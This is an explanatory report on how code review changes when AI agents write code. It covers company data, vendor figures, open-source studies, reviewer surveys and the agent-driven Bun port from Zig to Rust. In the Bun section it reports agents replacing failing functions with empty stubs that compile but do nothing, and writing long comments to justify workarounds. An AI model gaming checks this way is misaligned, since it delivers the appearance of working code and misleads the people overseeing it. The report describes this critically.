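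Gill would sort changes by how they could fail and how much they could affect. He sends changes to payment logic, authorisation rules, database structure and interfaces shared by several teams to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. This is safer than sorting by size, but someone still has to recognise that an edit affects payments. Configuration changes are a particular danger. Meta says they are another large source of its incidents, after code changes, and that its models for predicting their risk are at an earlier stage.

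The post *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web hosting company Vercel, distinguishes between agreeing on what to build and verifying that it works, and argues that most changes in a mature codebase need only verification. The login change would pass verification because the code does exactly what its author intended, but nobody has agreed that customers should stay logged in for a month on a library computer.

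The worked example doesn't show this danger because it counts every fault equally. Compared with reading everything, the best version lets through 1.5 more low-risk faults and 3.2 fewer high-risk ones. It does more harm overall if the average low-risk fault is more than about twice as harmful as the average high-risk one. Normally it would be far less harmful, but a single fault rated low-risk that exposes customers' data could raise the average.

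### Where the freed time goes

The good result in the example depends entirely on reviewers catching 70% of the faults instead of 50%, and no company described here has shown that this happens.

The closest evidence is a randomised trial at Meta, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% and assigned an extra reviewer to about half of them. Diff authors who tried to merge without resolving the warning saw a message asking for a reason, and could continue after giving one. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on the diffs with an extra reviewer, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. About 10% more ended with a risk score below the high-risk threshold.

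But the time reviewers spent looking at the code rose by only 0.97%, so naming an extra reviewer evidently didn't lead to much extra reading. Paraspatki and colleagues didn't measure incidents, and a lower score may mean only that the author changed what the model bases its score on. The trial also didn't give anyone more time, so reviewers with fewer diffs might still read more carefully. But it suggests that a company shouldn't count on a jump from 50% to 70% just because it has directed people to the dangerous changes.

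Engineers may not want to spend the time on review. Houck cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code. Their managers may also prefer that they build new features. Houck also worries that colleagues will learn less when they no longer read each other's changes, and Adams and colleagues warn that this loss may grow as RADAR covers more diffs.

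Even if a team reserves the time it saves for review, growing output may soon use it up. If each of the 1,000 changes takes 15 minutes to read, review takes 250 hours, and skipping the low-risk group frees 150 of them. When output reaches two and a half times its old level, the high-risk changes alone take 250 hours. Meta's code per developer roughly tripled in a year.

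## A company that set out to double its output: what happened to review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineering staff a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow what happened next, including how people's reviews changed as output grew.

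The company, which the paper doesn't name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The data covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and includes logs of who used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code each month. In the four months before May 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

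Other things changed at the company over that year, so the ratio overstates what AI did. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after their first use of an AI tool. Developers started in different months, and 113 of the 564 never started, which helps to distinguish the effect of the tools from events that affected everyone. After removing all company-wide monthly changes, they estimate that AI use had raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Most of that gain built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because one stricter method gave a smaller estimate that wasn't statistically significant, and because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

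The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers don't seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. Some of the extra lines may just be wordier code.

He and colleagues call their result an "upper envelope", meaning that other companies should expect to gain less. The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, and it paid for the tools with no per-person limit. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. It also had a lot of new code, where AI tools helped most. They raised output by about 44% in repositories from 2022 or later, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The upper limit applies only to the gain in output, so another company could lose more of its human review than this one did.

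### Who did the reviewing

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The number of reviewers kept pace with the number of active developers, which must also have grown about 1.5 times if total output tripled while output per developer doubled. The load per reviewer rose because each developer was producing twice as much.

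The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also included comments less often. People commented on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without writing anything stayed near half.

Percentages don't show how much the totals grew, so the table below applies these shares to the growth in volume. It assumes that the starting shares still held in early 2025. The AI reviews overlap with the other rows.

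| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewed | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number of reviews with comments grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the growth, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer could give careful attention to only a fixed number of pull requests and simply approved the rest.

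A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, especially if the change is small and has nothing wrong in it. But if reviewers had read all the extra code as closely as before, they would presumably have commented more.

Careful reading seems to have declined well before the amount of code made it impossible. The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month before the target and 12,500 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague would need 13 hours to read the first amount and 31 to read the second. Developers were active on about 15 days a month, so 31 hours is roughly two hours per active day, the same as in the earlier example of the team of ten. This estimate is crude, because some of those lines are deletions or generated files, and some developers may not review at all.

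Waiting times rose in 2025 as reviewers fell behind, until the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure dropped in early 2026. But for pull requests on which a person had commented, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the growth. So careful review never regained its old speed, and the company got faster by sending fewer changes through it. Late in the period, the company also began to let an AI approve some pull requests.

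Reviewers seem to have treated code from agents like any other code. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Labeled pull requests were as likely to get a human review as unlabeled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month. They took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing, but went through no more rounds of correction.

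### What a steady revert rate can hide

He and colleagues found that merge and revert rates held roughly steady. The company deploys every merged change automatically, so there was no later stage where a person might have caught what reviewers missed. If the changes nobody read had been breaking the service much more often, engineers would have had to revert many more of them, so the steady revert rate is evidence that they were not.

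The revert rate is much less sensitive to a moderate decline. Like the Claude Code team's figure, it leaves out faults that nobody notices and those that engineers repair without undoing the change. Agents make such repairs easier, so engineers may choose them more often. Suppose engineers notice 40 faults in 1,000 changes, revert 20 and repair 20. If faults then double to 80 per 1,000 changes and agents repair 60 of them, engineers still revert 20, and the revert rate stays at 2%.

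The company's records are consistent with this account but don't prove it. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The extra fixes might mean that new code had more bugs, or that engineers were finally fixing old ones. Labelling might also explain part of the increase, because the researchers sorted pull requests mainly by title and branch name, and AI tools may title the same work differently.

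He and colleagues tried to settle this by checking what developers did after their changes were merged. Developers of AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which a defect wouldn't cause. That suggests they were busier overall, and the difference between the two increases was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The check misses any fault that a colleague repaired or that took more than two weeks to appear.

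An earlier version of the paper reported that engineers reverted AI-labelled changes less often than others. A later version describes the same numbers as the chance that a pull request is itself a revert. If the later description is correct, the numbers show only that engineers used AI less often to write reverts than for other changes, and don't measure how often they had to undo AI-written code.

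The data also leave out incidents, customers' bug reports and how hard the code will be to change in two years. He and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the steady rates only as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

### A vendor's data show rising incidents

Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is much more negative. Faros AI, which sells software that measures engineering teams, used two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most.

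Median time in review rose by 441.5%, according to Faros AI's *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*. Merges without any review, by a person or an agent, rose by 31.3%. Faros AI doubts that companies chose this and thinks reviewers couldn't keep up. It also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%.

The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with Faros AI's other figures. It reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%. For a team of constant size, that would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request. To get 242.7%, the number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half. Most likely, the figures come from different sets of teams, or a few teams with almost no incidents at the start pull the average up, since going from one incident to five is a 400% increase. The bug figures are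 more consistent with each other. Bugs rose by 54% per developer and 28.7% per pull request, about what the growth in pull requests would predict.

Faros AI also published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use. This is a sensible precaution against noise, but it means a measure that didn't change couldn't appear in the report. Readers wouldn't know, for example, if the revert rate had stayed flat across all 4,000 teams.

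The two sources conflict less than they appear to from their headlines. A company can have more incidents while its revert rate stays level. The baselines also differ, because He and colleagues followed one company month by month, whereas Faros AI compared quarters that may be more than a year apart. A team may have become better at recording incidents in between.

Agents also reviewed a larger share of pull requests at the company that doubled its output, about 84% compared with 25% in the Faros AI data, so at most about 16% of that company's pull requests went without any review. Perhaps the agents there caught enough problems to make up for the missing human reviewers, but no one has tested this. It seems safe to say that the 242.7% rise isn't a general rule. At a company whose volume had tripled, it would have increased incidents more than tenfold, and the revert rate probably wouldn't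 have stayed level.

Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, gives the vendors' figures more weight because the organisations behind them have no common agenda and some compete. The agreement between the figures is some evidence, but companies that sell measurement and companies that sell review bots both gain when managers worry about AI-written code, even if they are rivals.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the interests. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report, covers data from LinearB, another company that sells tools for engineering managers. LinearB found that agents' changes wait more than five times as long for review as other changes. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that AI-labelled ones waited only about 15% longer for a first human review. LinearB counted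 changes that agents made on their own, which often have no engineer to ask for a review. The label in He and colleagues' study covers any work that the company attributed to AI.

### What engineers say about their own reviews

Company records show who clicked "approve" but not what that person understood. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked about this in a survey that Kerner describes. It ran the survey in the US and Europe, and 325 of the 377 respondents finished it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells review bots, so it benefits if people conclude that human reviewers are struggling.

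Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Review looked much weaker at the company with the target, but someone working there in April 2026 could also have truthfully said that people reviewed most of the code. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, though they commented on only 21%.

The answers about understanding support this reading. Of the respondents, 58% said they grasp the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much damage it could do.

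Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. This is also consistent with the 82%, because a bot can read a change before a person does, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying the flags removes false alarms but doesn't reveal what the bot missed.

Figures for how common AI review is vary widely, and they measure different things. An earlier LeadDev report from 2026 found that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% a year before. The 47% describes respondents' organisations, and the 25% from Faros AI is a share of pull requests. Comparing the three figures can't show how fast AI review is spreading. The rise from 17% to 28% probably does show this, if LeadDev asked similar people the same question both times.

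### Who answers for a change nobody read?

Survey respondents also considered a harder case, in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it, and an automated system merges it. Asked who is accountable for how the change behaves in production, 48% named the person who requested it and 14% named the person who approved it, according to Kerner. The remaining 38% chose neither.

If Priya asks an agent to change how the online shop calculates refunds, naming her as the person responsible is appealing because she knows what the change is for and is more likely to check it if she will get the blame. Intercom's rule that whoever ships a change must watch it go live follows the same reasoning, as did GitHub's position in 2025.

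But someone can be accountable for code without being able to judge it. Priya may be among the 58% who know what a change is meant to do but not how it does it. Someone in customer support who requests a change in a chat channel may not be able to read code at all. And when an agent opens a pull request in response to an automatic alert, there is no requester to name. ETN reports LinearB's finding that agents' changes often lack a clear owner, which suggests that this already happens.

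The low figure for the approver is less surprising given that no person approved the change in the survey's scenario. But somebody decided that changes of that kind could merge without a person reading them, and that person seems a better candidate for responsibility than either of the survey's answers. A requester can't see how often the bot misses faults across hundreds of changes, but whoever wrote the approval policy can measure this and tighten the rules.

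He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may merge without human review, to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and to monitor which code people no longer read. At the shop, the product manager who asked for the help-page correction would still have to check that it gives customers 30 days to return an item. But if the agent typed 60 and the change merged unread, the shop should also question whoever decided that help pages don't need human review.

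## Agent-written changes in open-source projects: who reviews them

Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes. The maintainers who decide what to merge are often volunteers, and the person proposing a change may be a stranger using a coding agent. These projects' pull requests and comments are public on GitHub, so researchers can compare thousands of them, whereas the study of the company that doubled its output had to rely on one firm's records.

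### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Much of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 of them from 116,211 repositories. They cover five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Studies of review mostly use a smaller part of the dataset, which has fuller records of comments and reviews. It contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. (GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, so stars are a rough measure of popularity.)

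This smaller part covers data up to 1 August 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), so it ends more than a year before GitHub let Copilot's approvals count. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex in it, about 65% of the total, and only 459 from Claude Code, so averages mostly describe Codex.

AIDev identifies an agent by its own bot account, by labels that the agent's platform adds, or by details stored with the code changes. An agent that works through a person's account and leaves no such mark, as Priya's might, doesn't appear in the dataset. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) also checked AIDev's comparison set of human-written pull requests and removed 1,044 that bots or agents had written.

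The rule used to detect agent pull requests can greatly change how many are counted. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) started with about 4.6 million possible agent pull requests from the CodAGE dataset. They set aside 38% of them, nearly always because the only evidence was a branch name such as "codex/", which a person can type. Some other studies accept such names as evidence.

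### Who leaves a recorded review

Duma and colleagues counted who had reviewed the 33,596 pull requests in the popular repositories. The shares below come from their counts.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | – |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |

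(The paper's text prints 40.34% instead of 31.1% for the last group, which would bring the reviewed groups to 109%.)

The first two rows add up to 84%, so people left a recorded review on only about one in six of the agents' pull requests. But a maintainer may read a change and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues can't tell this silent approval from no review, so they count every pull request without comments as unreviewed. At the company that doubled its output, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, and this method would have missed all of those reviews.

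The 84% also looks much less alarming next to human-written code. In repositories where AIDev has pull requests from both agents and people, human review was about as rare for people's code as for agents'. No human review was recorded for 69.9% of the agents' pull requests and 69.2% of the people's. Agent pull requests in these repositories were more likely to get some kind of review than those in the full set, and only 29% had none at all. Many of the other projects may have only one active maintainer, with no colleague to review an agent's change.

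What people wrote did depend on whether the pull request came from an agent or a human. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. If we leave out these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote an average of about 1.4 comments on each agent pull request they took part in and 2.4 on each human one. Both averages overstate how much reviewing people did, because they include remarks like "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me). The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so agents may have had easier work.

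*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports much more human review in 2,135 repositories for AI research and development. These repositories belong to AI developers and other large organisations, so many of their contributors are probably paid staff. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs.

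That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI caused it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. If so, a project's average review rate can look healthy while its most productive contributors merge most of their code without a colleague's review. The 80% isn't directly comparable with Duma and colleagues' figures, because a formal review on GitHub can be an approval without a comment.

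### Which products review which

In AIDev's popular repositories, agents were the only reviewers for more than half of the reviewed changes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb studied which AI products do these reviews, using public GitHub events from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Of the 2.83 million pull requests by agents that they found, 8.8% had a review by an identifiable AI product. The share with an agent's review was about 35% in AIDev's popular repositories, perhaps because busy projects are more likely to install review bots.

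| Agent that wrote the change | AI-reviewed pull requests | Reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |

(A few thousand pull requests had reviews from both the same product and another one, and count twice.)

Copilot mostly reviewed its own changes, which is easy to arrange because GitHub sells both the coding agent and the review tool. Another product nearly always reviewed Claude Code's changes, though this may have changed because Anthropic released its own review bot only in March 2026. Copilot was also the most common reviewer of other products' code, mainly Codex's.

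Three of the four review bots with enough data commented more on their own product's pull requests than on other agents'. A bot that was lenient toward its own product's code might be expected to comment less. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on Copilot's pull requests and 1.49 on other agents'. Devin and Amazon Q showed a similar difference, while Codex commented about equally on both. In most cases the difference was small and came largely from a minority of pull requests with very many comments.

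These counts don't show whether a bot overlooks mistakes in its own product's changes, since a bot can write ten comments about naming and still miss a fault that deletes customer records. The changes also differed in size, language and project. For a single reviewer, CodeRabbit, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that 35% of comments on Claude Code's changes suggested restructuring working code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. The difference may reflect the kind of work people give each agent.

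Two products may also run on the same model, and one product may use several. So the data can't resolve the earlier worry that Claude misses its own mistakes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment that could help. Researchers would plant known faults in realistic pull requests, then compare reviewers using the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

### Why more discussion doesn't mean better code

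Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, tried to measure the quality of 7,416 comments that 29 bots left on 4,532 agent pull requests from AIDev. A language model, GPT-5.1, rated each comment from 1 to 10, and people checked a sample of 200. The comments averaged 8.7 for brevity but only 7.0 for clarity and 6.9 for relevance to the code.

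Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, and their comments were less relevant on average. Both relationships were weak, with correlations of 0.19 and −0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Comment quality had almost no relationship with the time to merge. The paper says at one point that pull requests with more relevant comments were merged more often, but then reports a correlation of −0.09, a slight negative relationship. A correlation this close to zero is a poor basis for advice in either direction.

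Fatima and colleagues conclude that a large number of bot comments delays a pull request. This may be true, since someone has to deal with the comments, but the size of the change could explain the same pattern. Suppose 100 small changes get one bot comment each and merge within a day, while 100 large ones get five comments each and take four days because they need more testing. The changes with more comments would merge more slowly even though the comments caused no delay. Size could also explain the lower relevance, if bots are worse at commenting usefully on large changes.

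*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of exchange when a person reviewed AI-written code than when a person reviewed human-written code. The average for human-written code was 1.76 rounds, so the increase is about 0.2 rounds per conversation, or about one extra round in every five conversations.

The extra exchanges might mean that reviewers found more faults, that they had more trouble understanding the code, or only that agents answer more often. In two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code, an agent continued after the person's first round, whereas a human author may just correct the line without replying. Conversations that an AI reviewer started had 30.6% fewer rounds than the human baseline, which could mean that they were efficient or that authors ignored the bot.

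Code changes after a comment are better evidence, because they show that someone acted on it. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change, compared with between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. Comments attached to a particular piece of code led to changes more often than general ones about the whole pull request. Today's bots may do better than the earlier tools in the study. But a change isn't necessarily an improvement. If a repair agent acts on every comment, including the wrong ones, close to 100% of comments will lead to a change.

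Merge decisions are an even weaker measure of quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of later fixes to agents' code, cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. A maintainer may reject sound code because somebody else has already solved the problem or the project doesn't want the feature. The study also cites a finding that developers modify agents' merged code less often than people's, but that when they do, it is more often to correct the code than to adapt it to new needs. Neither finding shows whether review made a difference.

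None of these studies randomly assigned changes to different kinds of review. The projects chose which changes to review and how, so the studies can't show that review improved the code.

### What reviewers say they need

Public records can't show why a reviewer hesitates, so Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Two 2026 papers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough*, report the results. Because both papers use the same survey, their agreement doesn't strengthen the findings.

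| Respondents who... | For human-written changes | For AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval when they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
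| Pause the review when nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents used tests more on AI-written code but trusted them less as a reason to approve it. For complicated logic, 65% said they ran or inspected the tests, compared with 52% for human-written code. The lower trust makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests, because they may repeat its mistake, as in the "SPRING 20" example. About a fifth of respondents said they checked AI-written changes by rewriting some of the logic, nearly twice the share for human-written changes.

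The difference was especially large for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. If the automated checks passed, 52% of respondents would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI's. Few would accept security changes from either on those terms. Their caution about refactoring seems reasonable, because it is hard to test completely whether the code still behaves the same way.

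These answers describe what respondents believe they do. The questions about human-written code always came first, which may have encouraged respondents to answer differently for AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI version of the question about accepting changes emphasized explanation more, so it may exaggerate the gap.

The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with the public record, where people took part in agents' pull requests about as often as in human ones and wrote fewer substantive comments. How the researchers recruited respondents may explain some of this. They emailed developers from AIDev's projects only if those developers had posted at least one review comment, which excluded maintainers who merge without commenting from that part of the survey. They also recruited from other projects and through LinkedIn. Reviewers may also have become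 more cautious since 2025.

### Who bears the cost

Using an agent reduces the work of writing a change but may not reduce the work of checking it. One survey respondent described submissions where AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues call the missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply whatever the author left out. In the survey, 78% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

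Companies have this problem too, but they can more easily hold the person who submitted a change responsible for it. Priya's manager can ask her to repair her refund code if it fails, and at Intercom she would have to watch it go live. A stranger who sends an agent's code to an open-source project can disappear after the merge, and a volunteer then has to maintain it, perhaps for years. Unlike an employee, though, a maintainer is free to refuse the code. Of the respondents, 65% said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if its description was vague and generic, and 51% said the same of one that was very large and not clearly divided into parts.

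Agent-written changes are hard on newcomers to open-source projects. Earlier research cited by Rahman and colleagues found that casual contributors made up nearly half of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2% of code changes. Maintainers accept the extra work of reviewing these changes partly because some newcomers learn and stay. A neat, well-described change used to be a sign that its author had made an effort, but an agent can now produce one from a one-sentence prompt.

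Respondents gave more weight to what a newcomer did during the review than to their GitHub profile. A professional answer to the first comments strongly influenced 82% of respondents, and evidence of testing strongly influenced 81%, but an active GitHub profile strongly influenced only 23%. If they suspected a careless AI submission, 56% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the code. Only 13% would close a pull request because it looked like unedited AI output.

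Projects may be harsher than these answers suggest. A study of 294 repositories, which Rahman and colleagues also cite, estimates that as AI contributions spread, the merge rate of one-time contributors fell about 18% below what it would otherwise have been. Newcomers may now be sending worse code, which would mean that review still works. Or tired maintainers may also be rejecting more good code, which would mean that projects are losing people they need.

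### What project policies require

Few popular projects appear to have a written policy on AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found one in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. Of these policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, so outright bans seem to have been uncommon. Most of the policies required human involvement (74%), and about half required contributors to disclose their use of AI (51%).

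Some projects have vague rules on disclosing AI use. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, asks contributors to disclose it if AI produced a "significant portion" of their code. Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, asks people to mention AI if they used it "meaningfully". An engineer who lets an agent write the tests and then edits them could honestly decide either way about whether to disclose it.

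A later study of 281 policies, Hora and colleagues (2026), *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found that 67% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing or testing the code or answering questions about it. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, a programming tool, want a person to understand what the AI produced. By contrast, the maintainers of Plate, a text-editor framework, openly welcome AI-written pull requests.

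Only 43% of the policies explicitly make someone accountable. Mastodon, the social network software, names the human contributor as the "sole party responsible for the contribution". With such a rule, contributors know what the project expects, and maintainers have a clear reason to close a pull request. But in practice, maintainers still carry the risk once they merge.

Survey respondents asked for rules that a maintainer can check before reading the code. One wanted a limit on how many AI-written pull requests a contributor may have open at once. Another wanted database changes to include a plan for undoing them, and a third wanted the responsible owner to review anything that affects login or permissions. A project can automate the first rule and enforce the third through CODEOWNERS. Checking that a contributor understands the code is much harder, because an agent can also write convincing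 answers to a reviewer's questions.

Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite found more disclosure and fuller review discussions in projects with explicit AI policies. But a project with enough maintainers to write a policy probably also has more people to review code, so the policy may not be the cause.

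## Tests in place of readers: the Bun rewrite, StrongDM and METR's maintainer study

Some teams judge most of their agents' code by how it behaves, without reading it. This approach scales better than human review, but it works only if the checks catch the faults a reader would have caught, which depends largely on where the tests come from.

### What each check can catch

Suppose an agent rewrites the online shop's refund code. The shop pays refunds of up to £50 automatically, and a member of staff has to approve larger ones. The change might go through these checks:

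| Check | How it works | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | Confirms that each value is of the right kind, such as a number or a date | A customer's name where the refund amount belongs | A limit of £5,000 instead of £50, since both are numbers |
| Static analysis | Searches the code for known kinds of mistake | A password written into the code | A mistake in the shop's own rules |
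| Unit test | Runs one small piece of code on a chosen input | A £60 refund that goes out without approval | A fault at an amount nobody tested |
| End-to-end test | Operates the whole site as a customer would | A refund button that no longer reaches the payment service | A fault on a route through the site that nobody tested |
| Comparison with the old version | Runs both versions on the same requests | A refund that has changed by accident | A mistake in both versions |
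| Staged release | Gives the new version to a few customers first | A crash that only real customers' data causes | A fault too rare or slow to appear among those customers |
| Automatic rollback | Restores the old version when a monitored figure passes a limit | A release that makes many payments fail | A wrong refund that causes no error |

Type checks and static analysis are quick and cover lines that no test runs, but they apply general rules about code. Only a test can check the shop's own rules, such as that no refund above £50 goes out without approval, and an ordinary test covers only the cases someone thought of. A property test still needs someone to think of the rule, but it then checks that rule against thousands of generated amounts.

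A staged release doesn't require anyone to think of the case in advance, but many customers may have to use the new version before a rare fault shows up. Say the shop handles 10,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them, or 100, through the new version. If a fault affects one order in 500, there is about an 82% chance that none of those 100 orders triggers it. If the shop sends 10% instead, the chance falls to about 14%, but the fault then affects two customers a day on average.

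Automatic rollback depends on a number the team already monitors. If the new code refunds £15 instead of £10, no error appears and the number of refunds stays normal. A rollback, like a revert, wouldn't recover the overpaid money.

In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) would let agents work without a human reader only where a check uses few resources, runs often, returns a result immediately and is hard to fake. Unit tests easily meet the first three conditions. Whether they are hard to fake depends on who wrote them and who can edit them.

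### How one engineer ported Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Claude Code depends on it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that Bun often crashed or leaked memory because its code released memory too early, twice or never. He decided to port Bun to the language Rust because its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

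Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thinks porting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows in Claude Code, which ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. At Anthropic's prices for outside customers, the work before the merge would have cost around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models, so the company benefits if the port looks like a success.

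Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each of those three files, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. Most later workflows followed the same pattern. The reviewing agents worked in separate sessions and didn't see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code. In one example, new code asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the memory after it was freed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent found the mistake.

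The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as a list of tasks. When Sumner asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours. Throughout the project he preferred to correct the instructions that produced bad code rather than the code itself.

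The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged a change of about a million lines.

People hadn't read all of those lines, but Sumner hadn't relied on tests alone. He read a lot of the old and new code side by side, partly to check that the reviewing agents were finding real differences.

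### What Bun's tests proved

On one version of Linux, Bun's test suite ran 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million comparisons. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they work the same way whichever language Bun is written in. They also existed before the port, so the agents couldn't build their own misunderstandings into them. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, though he doesn't say whether they edited any.

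When the tests passed, they showed that the new Bun gave the expected result in each tested case. They showed nothing about other cases, and the port introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before a change and broke after it. The team has fixed all 19. Sumner describes several:

- A line of Zig checked a condition and also added a file to a list. The Rust equivalent disappears from release builds, and the step that added the file disappeared with it. The feature worked in debug builds but broke for some users of the release build.
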